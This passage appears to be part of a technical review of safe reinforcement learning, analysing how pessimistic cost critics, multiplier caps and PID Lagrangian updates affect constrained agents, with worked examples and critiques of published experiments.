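Even when λ* is finite, λ can overshoot it and become large during training. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) proves, under an additional condition, that its multipliers never exceed 20mL²/ρ², where m is the number of constraints, L the number of steps per episode and ρ the slack. For one constraint, 10 steps and a slack of 2, this limit is 500, while λ* is at most 5 if each step earns at most 1 reward.

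### Which cost signal moves the multiplier?

An algorithm can use the pessimistic estimate in both the policy's objective and the multiplier update, or only in the objective. The consequences below are derived from the update rule, not from experiments.

Suppose the pessimistic cost estimate is too high by the same amount b for every action in every state. In the policy's objective, this subtracts λb from every action's value and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the error does harm only through the multiplier λ. If λ is updated with the pessimistic estimate, it settles when J_C + b = d, and the agent behaves as if its budget were d − b. If b is larger than the slack d − J_C of every policy, λ never stops growing. If λ is updated with the measured cost instead, it settles when J_C = d, and the error has no effect.

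Proportional inflation has a similar effect. If the estimate is always 1.25 times the true cost, updating the multiplier with the estimate reduces a budget of 25 to an effective budget of 20. If the multiplier is updated with measured cost instead, it settles at λ*/1.25. The policy's penalty is this smaller multiplier times the inflated estimate, which equals λ* per unit of true cost.

Real inflation is uneven, because ensembles disagree most where data are scarce. Consider an agent with a budget of 25 and three possible behaviours:

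| Behaviour | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Familiar | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 20 | 27.5 |

The best safe policy splits its episodes equally between the fast and the unfamiliar behaviour, for a reward of 50 at a cost of 25, but the agent never finds it. The fast behaviour has the highest score when λ is below 3, and the familiar one does when λ is above 3. The multiplier settles at 3, and the agent mixes those two for a reward of 45. Its measured cost is exactly 25, so the multiplier stays there. Because the agent never tries the unfamiliar behaviour, it collects no data that would lower that behaviour's estimated cost.

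Uneven inflation can even cause runaway growth in λ when the measured cost drives it. Suppose a single behaviour, with true and estimated costs of 26, replaces the fast and familiar ones. Once λ is high enough, the agent always prefers this behaviour to the unfamiliar one, whose estimated cost is 27.5. The measured cost stays 1 above the budget, so λ keeps rising. The agent violates the real constraint indefinitely, although a safe behaviour is available.

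Measured cost has other drawbacks. If the designer added b as a safety margin, the agent now uses up that margin. The measurement also needs fresh episodes from the current policy, and it is noisy. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 5, the average of ten episodes still has a standard error of about 1.6.

Published methods use all of these signals. In CAL, Wu and colleagues use the ensemble's upper bound in both the policy's objective and the multiplier update, so a constant b lowers the effective budget. Their comparison method, SAC-Lag, uses an ordinary cost critic in both places, and the critic's error has the same role as b. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) also update λ from an ordinary critic, but they minimise cost while requiring a minimum reward.

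*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses a feedback controller that compares the current policy's cost with the budget. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) averages the recorded costs over a batch of steps. Neither method deliberately inflates its cost critic, so their results don't show how well a multiplier updated from measured costs works alongside a pessimistic critic.

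### R3C and the worst-case multiplier

A pessimistic signal can also come from uncertainty about the environment. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) trains simulated robots that must still meet their constraints if the physics changes. Its method, R3C (robust return, robust constraint), acts in one standard simulator, but at each step it also generates the next states that would follow under altered physics, such as a walking robot with shorter thighs. The cost critic learns from the worst of these states for cost, and the reward critic from the worst for reward. The multiplier rises when the worst-case cost is above the budget and falls when it is below.

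This estimate can exceed the cost in any of the simulators, because the worst next state may come from a different simulator at each step. In effect, the critic estimates the cost for a robot whose thighs change length as it walks.

Mankowitz and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks, with five random seeds each, and tested them under physics not used in training. Averaged over these tests, R3C reduced the amount by which cost exceeded the budget from 0.18 to 0.10 with one base algorithm and from 0.19 to 0.10 with the other. Average reward rose from 673 to 734 and from 599 to 752, respectively. A variant that was pessimistic only about cost improved safety nearly as much but raised reward less. Pessimism about cost therefore need not reduce reward when the conditions it guards against occur.

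In the walking task with altered thighs, the multipliers of the methods without worst-case costs quickly fell to zero in the standard simulator, since the agents met the constraint without needing a penalty. R3C's multiplier stayed above zero and was noisier, even though its cost in that simulator was well under the budget. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to the other simulators, where the agent may still violate the constraint, and acknowledge that the policy may be too conservative. A multiplier that stays positive while the measured cost is under budget is to be expected when λ is updated from a pessimistic estimate. The multiplier did not run away, and it was unlikely to in these experiments, because the researchers chose budgets that the agent could meet while still solving the task.

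### What a large multiplier does to training

The policy's gradient is ∇J_R − λ∇J_C. With plain gradient steps and a fixed learning rate, the cost part of each step is 743 times as large at λ = 743 as at λ = 1. Bohez and colleagues observed that λ can grow very large while the agent still violates its constraint. This also makes the combined value of reward and cost large, and many actor-critic methods are unstable when values are large or swing widely.

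Roy and colleagues tested this by training a video-game character for 7.5 million steps under the impossible constraint of never touching the ground, then for another 2.5 million under a feasible one. With an ordinary multiplier, λ kept growing, policy updates became larger and larger, the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. The constraint was truly infeasible, but the multiplier update would respond in the same way if the constraint were only estimated to be infeasible.

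Large multipliers also cause problems in proofs. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) explains that the policy learner's guarantees require bounded losses. Rewards and costs are already bounded, so the proof must show that the multipliers are bounded too.

### Normalising the multiplier

The simplest way to keep the steps small is to divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. Bohez and colleagues do this and also limit the range of log λ, so the quantity they optimise always keeps at least a small share ε of the weight. With ε = 0.01, λ can't exceed 99.

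Roy and colleagues use a softmax, which turns a set of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. Each constraint gets one weight and the reward gets what is left. In the experiment with the impossible constraint, the softmax kept both the multiplier and the critic's loss bounded.

Normalising controls the size of the policy's steps but does not restore the balance between reward and cost. At λ = 743 the reward still has only 0.1% of the weight. Roy and colleagues saw this imbalance when they imposed five constraints at once. Their agent used normalised multipliers and learned to satisfy the constraints, but failed its main task entirely. They then added a constraint requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and weighted the reward by that constraint's multiplier whenever it was larger than the reward's own weight. The agent then learned to do both. This helps if a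 policy exists that meets all the constraints. If a pessimistic bound has ruled out every such policy, the new constraint only adds another multiplier that competes with the first.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running sum of violations, which is one part of λ, with a weighted average, because the sum can rise rapidly when the constraint is tight. If the excess stays at 1.485, the average levels off at 1.485, while a sum would grow forever. The drawback is that the average decays to zero once the excess is gone, whereas a sum can keep λ positive. If the agent needs lasting pressure to stay within the budget, some violation has to remain to supply it.

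### Where to put the cap

Many algorithms cap λ at a maximum, λ_max. Ding and colleagues set it to 2/((1 − γ)ξ) for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. This is twice the largest possible λ*, and their proof uses the extra room to limit the constraint violation. The formula requires knowing the slack ξ. Under a pessimistic bound, the relevant slack is what remains after subtracting the conservatism gap, and if none remains, the formula gives no cap.

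Once λ reaches the cap and stays there, the agent is maximising reward minus a fixed weight times cost. The budget no longer affects its behaviour. Take the curved example again, with d = 25 and a constant inflation so large that no policy passes. The cap alone determines the outcome:

| λ_max | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.6 | 62.5 |
| 2.5 | 25.0 | 50 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
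| 743 | 15.0 | 0.2 |

A cap of 2.5 gives the best safe policy even though the estimated constraint is infeasible. But 2.5 is the true λ*, the weight the Lagrangian method was supposed to find. A lower cap lets the agent exceed the real budget, and a much higher one leaves it with little reward. Doubling the limit of 5, as Ding and colleagues would, gives a cap of 10, at which the agent earns only a quarter of the achievable reward. If the costs are inflated unevenly, even a cap equal to λ* may not give a safe policy.

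*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier to protect the reward. It tries fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest value tested before the average return drops to 75% or less of the return with no penalty. The caps range from 1 to 30 across five environments. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at between 25% and 46% of the cap, so the cap usually wasn't what limited it.

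To prioritize safety, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires a multiplier cap, λ_max, large enough that any reduction in cost outweighs any gain in reward. By its reasoning, the cap must exceed the largest possible change in reward divided by the smallest possible change in expected cost. If each step earns at most 1 reward, γ is 0.99, and the smallest change is a 1% probability of one unit of cost at step 100, the cap would have to be about 27,000. A cap that high would hardly limit the damage from estimated infeasibility.

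A multiplier that reaches its cap can also serve as a warning. Some methods learn a separate multiplier for each state. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) shows that this multiplier tends to infinity in states with no safe action, and clips it at λ_max. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for automated driving, treats a state as unsafe once its multiplier passes a threshold. If the multiplier follows a pessimistic estimate, however, a high value shows only that the estimate stayed above the budget, which can happen either because the state is unsafe or because the agent has too little data about it.

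## Why does an agent trained on inflated costs stop doing its task?

A runaway multiplier can by itself stop an agent from doing its task, because it leaves reward with almost no weight. An agent can also stop while the multiplier is moderate. An inflated cost critic can assign similar costs to dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones, so the policy no longer learns which way to change. An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions also never collects the data that would show which of them are safe.

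### When every action looks equally dangerous

Suppose a robot has three possible moves. The true probability of a crash is 0.02 for a familiar move, 0.05 for an unfamiliar one and 0.60 for a dangerous one. Adding a constant error, such as 0.2, to all three doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change the policy gradient.

Inflated costs cause trouble when they shrink the differences between moves. If the critic adds 0.9 to each move's estimated probability, the estimates become 0.92, 0.95 and 1, with the last capped because a probability cannot exceed 1. The gap between the unfamiliar move and the dangerous one shrinks from 0.55 to 0.05. Uneven inflation can close the gap even without a cap. If the critic adds 0.55 to the unfamiliar move alone, the two moves have the same estimate.

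*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics stall learning because of such flattened cost gradients. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because the policy follows the gradient of Q_R − λQ_C, and where Q_C is flat only the reward term contributes. A flat cost estimate on its own should therefore make the agent pursue reward without regard to cost, which wouldn't explain why it stops doing its task.

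A large multiplier partly explains why the agent stops. At λ = 99, a normalised objective gives reward only 1% of the weight, and a flat cost contributes no gradient, so the policy hardly changes. But a learned critic's predicted cost is never perfectly flat, and with this multiplier an accidental slope of 0.02 outweighs a reward slope of 1.9.

The other cause is action filtering. Many designs check each action's predicted cost against a threshold before the agent executes it. If every candidate fails the check, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, regardless of reward. That action may be to stay put.

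### Avoiding an action preserves its overestimate

A cost critic's overestimates tend to last longer than its underestimates. Suppose an action truly costs 20 and the budget is 25. If the critic predicts 10, the agent will probably take the action, incur a cost of about 20, and correct the prediction. If the critic predicts 30, the agent avoids the action, so the prediction stays at 30. In an ensemble, the critics may also keep disagreeing about that action, because they get no new data on it.

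*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek et al., 2019) describes the same effect for rewards and calls it pessimistic underexploration. Two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic and TD3, each train two reward critics and use the lower prediction. The policy moves towards the peak of this pessimistic estimate and narrows around it. If the peak is an error, the agent would have to try distant actions to find out, and a narrow policy rarely does. The paper reports evidence of this in a simulated four-legged robot. An optimistic error is easier to fix because it leads the agent to try the action whose value is wrong.

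The 2025 paper *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests agents in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route earns more reward and has a lower average cost, but a guard sometimes appears on it. An agent that ignores risk takes the short route, and a risk-averse agent should take the long one. When the guard was unlikely enough to appear, the risk-averse WCSAC agent took neither route. The paper attributes this failure to conservative exploration, caused by an overestimate of the long route's cost. The agent would have had to take the long route to correct that estimate.

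An agent that stops doing its task can look very safe if researchers report only its costs. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that several competing methods often achieved low costs by staying in safe but unproductive regions and never finishing the task. Researchers therefore need to report completion rates alongside costs.

### A critic trained to overestimate

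*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (CSC) describes the best-known design of this kind. A catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over, has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. The expected total cost is therefore the probability of failure, and the budget d is the highest acceptable probability.

The critic minimises

α (E_data[Q_C] − E_π[Q_C]) + ½ E_data[(Q_C − target)²].

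The second part is ordinary critic training. In the first part, E_π averages over actions that the current policy would choose, and E_data over actions in the stored experience. Minimising it raises the predicted cost of the policy's actions and lowers that of the stored ones. If the critic could set each value independently, the minimum would be at

Q_C(s, a) = target + α (π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1),

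where π_data(a|s) is the share of action a in the data for state s. At the paper's setting of α = 0.5, an action that makes up 20% of the data and 40% of the current policy's choices gets an extra 0.5. With the shares reversed, the prediction falls by 0.25.

So the rule itself penalises actions that the policy has recently come to favour, rather than inflating all costs equally, and the penalty fades as those actions enter the data. But a neural network can't set each value independently, so raising one prediction also raises predictions for similar inputs, and bootstrapping carries the increase to earlier states.

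CSC also filters actions. The agent draws an action from its policy and executes it only if Q_C is at most

(1 − γ)(d − recent failure rate).

With γ = 0.99 and the budget of 0.03 from the paper's main comparison, this threshold is at most 0.0003. If the recent failure rate exceeds the budget, the threshold is negative and no probability can fall below it. The agent draws up to 100 actions and, if none meets the threshold, takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

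In return, the paper proves a limit on failures after each policy update. With high probability,

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the cost of changing the policy. The number δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and A_max is the largest expected change in cost from following the new policy for one step. A more pessimistic critic has a larger Δ, and if Δ is large enough to cancel the last term, the new policy stays within the budget.

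At the published settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring ζ, this requires Δ to be at least 14 times A_max. To cover every possible update, the paper assumes that A_max may be as large as 2, which requires Δ to exceed 28. But the method caps Q_C at 1, so Δ cannot exceed 2. The guarantee can therefore hold only for updates where A_max is below about 0.14.

The paper also derives what safety costs in reward. After T updates, the policy's shortfall from the best reward is at most

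log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K (λ₀ + … + λ_{T−1})/(ηT),

where |A| is the number of actions and η is the policy's learning rate. The last term is the price of the constraint. A stricter budget raises K, in line with the slower learning the paper observed, but at the published settings K is about 5,600 and the budget changes it by at most 1. The sum of the multipliers matters far more. The proof assumes that λ falls throughout training and that the sum stays bounded. If λ levels off above zero, the last term stops shrinking, and if λ keeps rising, the term grows.

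The formula also does not account for paralysis, since a larger Δ improves its bound on reward. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that an extreme overestimate would leave no action able to pass the filter, so execution would stop. The limit of 100 draws prevents this but gives up the safety guarantee early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

In experiments on five simulated robot tasks, with four random seeds each, CSC reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. A stricter budget led to fewer failures but slower learning. On the hardest task, robot walking, every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing. These results suggest that conservative critics don't necessarily stop an agent from doing its task, at least at the levels of pessimism tested.

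### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues want to keep the caution of CSC but apply it only where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) measures uncertainty by how strongly a single sample can influence the critic's weights:

u(s, a) = gᵀ (Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + νI)⁻¹ g.

The vector g is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the critic's weights, so it shows which weights the prediction depends on. The sum runs over the samples in the current training batch, and νI is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. If many samples depend on the same weights, each has little influence. In a critic with one weight and 64 identical samples, u is 1/64 for each. A sample that depends on weights no other sample uses has u close to 1.

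USC turns this into a weight for the conservative part of the loss:

w = log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

For u = 1/64 and a low predicted cost, w is about 0.016. For u near 1 and a high predicted cost, w is about 1.39, almost 90 times as much.

The exact formula may not separate samples this well in a large network. The critic here has more than 65,000 weights and the batch has only 64 samples, so the gradients will usually point in different directions, which puts u near 1 for nearly all samples. Bethell and colleagues nevertheless found that prediction error rose almost steadily with predicted uncertainty, so their code may use an approximation that separates samples better.

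The critic's loss is

½ (Q_C(s, a) − target)² + ½ w [log Σ exp z(s, a′) − z(s, a)],

where z is the predicted cost after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. The actions a′ are random draws from the whole action space. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so the bracket compares the costliest-looking alternatives with the action in the data.

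Bethell and colleagues say that this term raises the predicted cost of alternative actions, as CSC does. But minimising the term with the signs as printed lowers the predicted cost of the alternatives and raises that of the recorded action. The same signs appear in the extended abstract that Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) published under the same title. Either the formula contains a misprint or USC works differently from its description.

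Weighting alone cannot end the cycle of avoidance. Bethell and colleagues note that regions with little data could stay over-penalised permanently, so they add a refinement step. After each update, the algorithm picks the most uncertain samples in the batch and finds each one's nearest neighbours with confident predictions. It then gives each uncertain sample a synthetic target cost, the average of its neighbours' costs weighted by inverse distance. If one neighbour is at distance 1 with cost 0 and another is at distance 3 with cost 0.2, the target is 0.05. A further penalty stops the critic from moving too far from its previous predictions.

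This refinement step fills gaps by assuming that nearby actions have similar costs, without collecting new data. The assumption is weakest at the edge of a hazard, where a small movement can change the cost sharply. The formula also appears to average the costs of single steps, although the critic predicts total future cost. If so, refinement would pull the critic's predictions down towards the cost of one step.

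### What the USC experiments found

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks, with five independent training runs per method. In two tasks a car drives to a goal among hazards, and in two it must press the correct button. The other two use a robot arm and a running robot with a speed limit. After training, the researchers evaluated each method in ten deployment runs per task.

On one task, CarGoal2, where the car must avoid 20 hazards, the mean squared error of the cost gradient was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for a plain critic and 0.10 for USC. USC's advertised 83% reduction is relative to the plain critic.

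These numbers show that the conservative critic's gradients were inaccurate, but not necessarily that they were flat. A flat map would have an error equal to the mean square of the true gradient, which the paper doesn't report. A map with steep slopes in the wrong places could also score 1.95. The conservative critic did best on a separate measure of how well each critic distinguished hazardous from safe areas, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for USC. The conservative agent also reached the goal in all ten deployment runs on this task, so its poor gradients did not stop it from completing the task.

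The agents that did stop were mostly on the button tasks. Each has a budget of 5:

| Method | CarButton1: success | Reward | Cost | CarButton2: success | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 90% | 5.36 | 71.4 | 100% | 9.09 | 31.3 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 100% | 6.22 | 43.7 | 100% | 7.73 | 47.3 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0% | 0.07 | 0 | 0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| RCPO | 0% | −0.01 | 0 | 30% | −5.30 | 101.8 |
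| Plain critic | 50% | 2.63 | 0 | 0% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% | 3.96 | 7.9 | 80% | 6.33 | 14.1 |
| USC without refinement | 100% | 7.65 | 22.2 | 100% | 9.59 | 24.0 |
| USC | 100% | 6.41 | 15.9 | 100% | 8.51 | 13.6 |

PID Lagrangian never pressed the right button, earned almost no reward and incurred no cost. The plain critic did the same on CarButton2. So did RCPO on CarButton1, where it trained on the reward minus a learned multiple of the cost. None of these methods deliberately inflates its cost estimate. The conservative critic does, and it completed far more runs than any of them. Pessimism about cost is therefore not the only reason agents stop doing their task, and it was not the main reason in this experiment.

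A more likely cause is the size of the cost reduction that the constraint required. During training, the agent without a safety mechanism had an average cost of 5.36 on CarGoal2, barely above the budget of 5. On the button tasks it averaged 9.5 and 10.3, so a safe agent had to cut costs by about half. An excess that large can raise the multiplier even when cost estimates are accurate, and an agent that has not yet learned to press the button safely can reduce its costs by doing nothing. USC updates its multiplier from measured costs, so inflated estimates from its critic could not raise the multiplier directly.

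The gap between the conservative critic and USC rests on few runs. On CarButton1, the conservative critic failed three times and USC never failed. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would occur in the conservative critic's runs about one time in ten. Across both button tasks, the count is five failures to none, which is stronger evidence. USC without refinement also succeeded every time, so the interpolated costs do not explain why the agent kept doing its task. Refinement did reduce deployment costs on both tasks.

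It is harder to say whether USC was safe. Its average deployment cost exceeded the stated budget on four of the six tasks, including 20.3 on CarGoal2 against a budget of 5. However, the deployment costs for the car tasks may be on a different scale from the training costs. In training, each contact with a hazard costs 0.2, so an average over ten runs would usually need two decimal places. Every reported average for the car tasks is a multiple of 0.1, as if each contact had cost 1. Dividing by five to match the training scale would bring USC's costs on CarGoal2 and the button tasks to between 2.7 and 4.1, all under budget. It would also lower the conservative critic's cost on CarButton1 to 1.6, leaving most of the budget unused.

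The other results do not depend on this conversion. USC's running robot averaged a cost of 0.2 in deployment, against a budget of 0.1. In training, USC averaged costs of 6.0 and 6.3 on the button tasks, above the budget of 5. The claim that USC reduces violations by about 40% comes from comparing the 6.0 with the cost of the agent that had no safety mechanism. On the same task, the conservative critic averaged a lower cost of 5.6 but earned less reward. USC took up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

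### Raising costs only near remembered danger

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), by Gao and colleagues, raises the cost estimate for states that resemble past violations. Unlike an ensemble bound, which penalises states far from familiar data, MICE adds almost no extra cost to unfamiliar states that are far from any remembered violation, so the agent remains free to explore them.

The algorithm stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the k = 10 most similar stored states and computes an extra cost

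c_I = √( Σ ξ / (distance² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001.

If all ten stored states are identical to the current one, c_I is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. The algorithm then normalises these values and trains the critic towards

c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′).

The factor β keeps the extra cost from becoming excessive. After each update, the algorithm compares the critic's prediction with discounted costs from recent episodes, then lowers β if the prediction was too high and raises it if it was too low. It also multiplies β by γⁿ at the n-th update, so that the extra cost eventually disappears and the critic can converge to the true cost. For γ = 0.99, γⁿ falls below 1% after about 460 updates.

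The guarantee has almost the same form as CSC's:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d − I + √(2φ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²,

where φ limits the size of the policy update and I is the expected discounted total of the added cost. MICE in effect lowers the budget by I, but the reduction depends on how often the policy goes near remembered danger. A policy that keeps well away loses almost none of its budget. As β fades, so does the extra protection.

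Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with six random seeds and a budget of 25. MICE violated the constraint much less often than the comparison methods and earned similar or higher rewards. The critic's error also moved towards zero. Taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates also reduced underestimation, but did not remove it.

In their most relevant experiment, they replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three reduced reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3, so more pessimism also made the agent less safe. This supports the view that where cost is added matters more than how much is added.

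MICE's memory contains only dangers that the agent has already met, so the agent gets no warning the first time it meets a new kind of hazard. Gao and colleagues also did not test MICE against a conservative critic. On two button tasks similar to those in the USC experiments, they compared it only with Constrained Policy Optimization. MICE satisfied the constraint better on those tasks and earned about the same reward.

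## Why do cost and multiplier oscillate, and what does PID control fix?

Training can fail to settle even when the budget can be met. Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons with a cost budget of 200. With the ordinary update for the multiplier λ, the cost oscillated around the budget throughout training, and λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. These oscillations occur because the update rule adds up past violations.

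### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

Control engineers call this kind of rule integral control because the correction is a running total of past errors. The total keeps growing as long as the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling fast. So λ peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget, when the cost no longer needs to fall. λ then starts to decrease, but it is still large enough to push the cost well below the budget.

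A small example shows the cycle. Suppose the agent earns 1 reward for each unit of cost x, so learning changes x at a rate of 1 − λ. The multiplier changes at a rate of 0.01(x − d). The two balance at x = d and λ = 1. If training starts with the cost 10 above the budget and λ = 1, then

x = d + 10 cos(0.1t) and λ = 1 + sin(0.1t).

λ peaks at 2 at t ≈ 16, when the cost is exactly d. The cycle repeats every 63 time units, and its amplitude never shrinks.

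John Platt and Alan Barr analysed the general case in 1988. Write the problem as minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x now stands for the policy's parameters, f is minus the reward, and g is the cost minus the budget. With a dot for the rate of change over training, the two updates are

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

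This is the equation of a weight on a spring, where the last term pulls the policy back towards the budget and A acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that the system settles on a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction. The friction comes entirely from the curvature of f and g. In the small example both are linear, so A is zero and the swings go on forever.

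### How a proportional term adds damping

Stooke and colleagues add a term to λ that is proportional to the current violation. The multiplier's rate of change becomes αg + βġ, and the equation becomes

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0.

The added friction is never negative and resists only movements that change the cost. With β = 0.2, the cost in the small example falls to the budget by t = 10, dips 1.35 below it, and then settles without further swings.

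They also study a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. In the small example, it would act like extra weight on the spring and slow every movement. Where the constraint is curved, it adds another force, which can act before a violation occurs but can also make training unstable.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that, near a well-behaved solution, the oscillation disappears once the proportional gain exceeds some finite value. Much larger gains make the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence. The right value depends on the unknown solution, so designers still have to tune it. The proof shows that PI control is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty for violations. It assumes one gradient step on the policy between multiplier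 updates. Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each batch of data, so the equivalence doesn't strictly cover their experiments.

Momentum, a common way to smooth gradient steps, does not stop the oscillation. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* gave theoretical and experimental reasons for this in 2024. This may be because the multiplier already lags, and momentum makes it depend even more on old violations.

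### The PID update, line by line

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The designer picks three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, and starts the accumulated error I at zero. In each training iteration, the algorithm does the following:

1. Measure the current policy's average cost per episode, J_C.
2. Compute the error: Δ = J_C − d.
3. Compute the rise in cost since the last iteration: ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev).
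4. Update the accumulated error: I ← max(0, I + Δ).
5. Set the multiplier: λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
6. Store J_C as J_prev, then update the policy using the new λ.

Line 3 ignores falling costs, so the derivative term can slow a cost increase but never a decrease. With K_P = K_D = 0, only the integral term remains, and the algorithm reduces to the ordinary update with step size K_I.

The table shows six iterations with d = 25, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.05 and K_D = 0.1, starting from a cost of 25. To make the two rules comparable, both use the same costs, although in real training the costs would depend on λ.

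| Iteration | Cost | Δ | I | ∂ | λ, integral only | λ, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 33 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 27 | 2 | 26 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 23 | −2 | 24 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 21 | −4 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The PID multiplier peaks with the cost in iteration 2. The integral-only multiplier peaks in iteration 4, when the cost is almost back to the budget, and is still 1.00 when the cost has fallen to 21.

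Measured costs are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms. The proportional term is a moving average that keeps 95% of its previous value at each iteration, and the derivative term compares costs 15 iterations apart.

### What the Safety Gym experiments found

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. They varied the integral gain K_I over at least three orders of magnitude, set the proportional gain K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, and ran each setting four times.

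With integral control alone, raising K_I made the cost swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the reward. Adding the proportional term reduced most swings to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. The researchers measured safety during training by summing the amount by which the cost exceeded the budget in each iteration. Proportional control reduced this total on all four tasks for K_I below 0.1. Above 0.1, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

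The lost reward at high K_I seems to come from large swings in the multiplier. On the button task with the four-legged robot, integral control with K_I = 0.1 kept the cost close to the budget. But over the first 500 iterations, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes of 0 and 1. When the weight is near 1, the agent learns almost nothing about reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn about reward in every iteration.

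The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the same task. In two further tests, the budget was raised midway through training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100, and the derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit. A sudden fall in a pessimistic bound also lets the agent incur more cost, so a more gradual climb could be useful if the new bound turns out to be wrong.

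The gains also depend on the units of reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the right λ and the right gains also grow tenfold. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. On the simplest task, learning was then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. This correction could backfire with a pessimistic critic whose predictions are almost flat. The cost gradient would be tiny, and rescaling it would magnify any slope caused by the critic's errors.

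### What changes when the cost signal is pessimistic?

These experiments used measured costs. If the controller instead receives a pessimistic cost bound, and some policies can keep that bound within the limit, the proportional term should still damp the oscillations, though around a lower true cost.

Delay is a more serious problem. A learned critic takes time to catch up with a changing policy, so λ responds to outdated cost estimates. In the small example, a short delay of D updates makes the swings of an integral-only controller grow. A proportional term prevents this growth only if K_P is larger than K_I × D. With K_I = 0.05 and a critic ten updates behind, K_P would have to exceed 0.5.

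If no policy can meet the bound, better damping can't stop λ from growing. In the five-critic example, the bound stays at 26.485 against a budget of 25. The proportional term settles at K_P × 1.485 and the derivative term at zero, but I grows by 1.485 at every update, so λ keeps growing too. More elaborate controllers have the same limitation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the overall disturbance to the agent's cost and compensates for it, with the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. It reduced oscillation in simulations, but it also acts only through λ, so it can't satisfy a bound that no policy can meet.

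### Windup

The published PID algorithm stops I from falling below zero but sets no upper limit. While the target cannot be met, I keeps growing, which control engineers call windup. The damage continues after the target can be met again, until I has shrunk.

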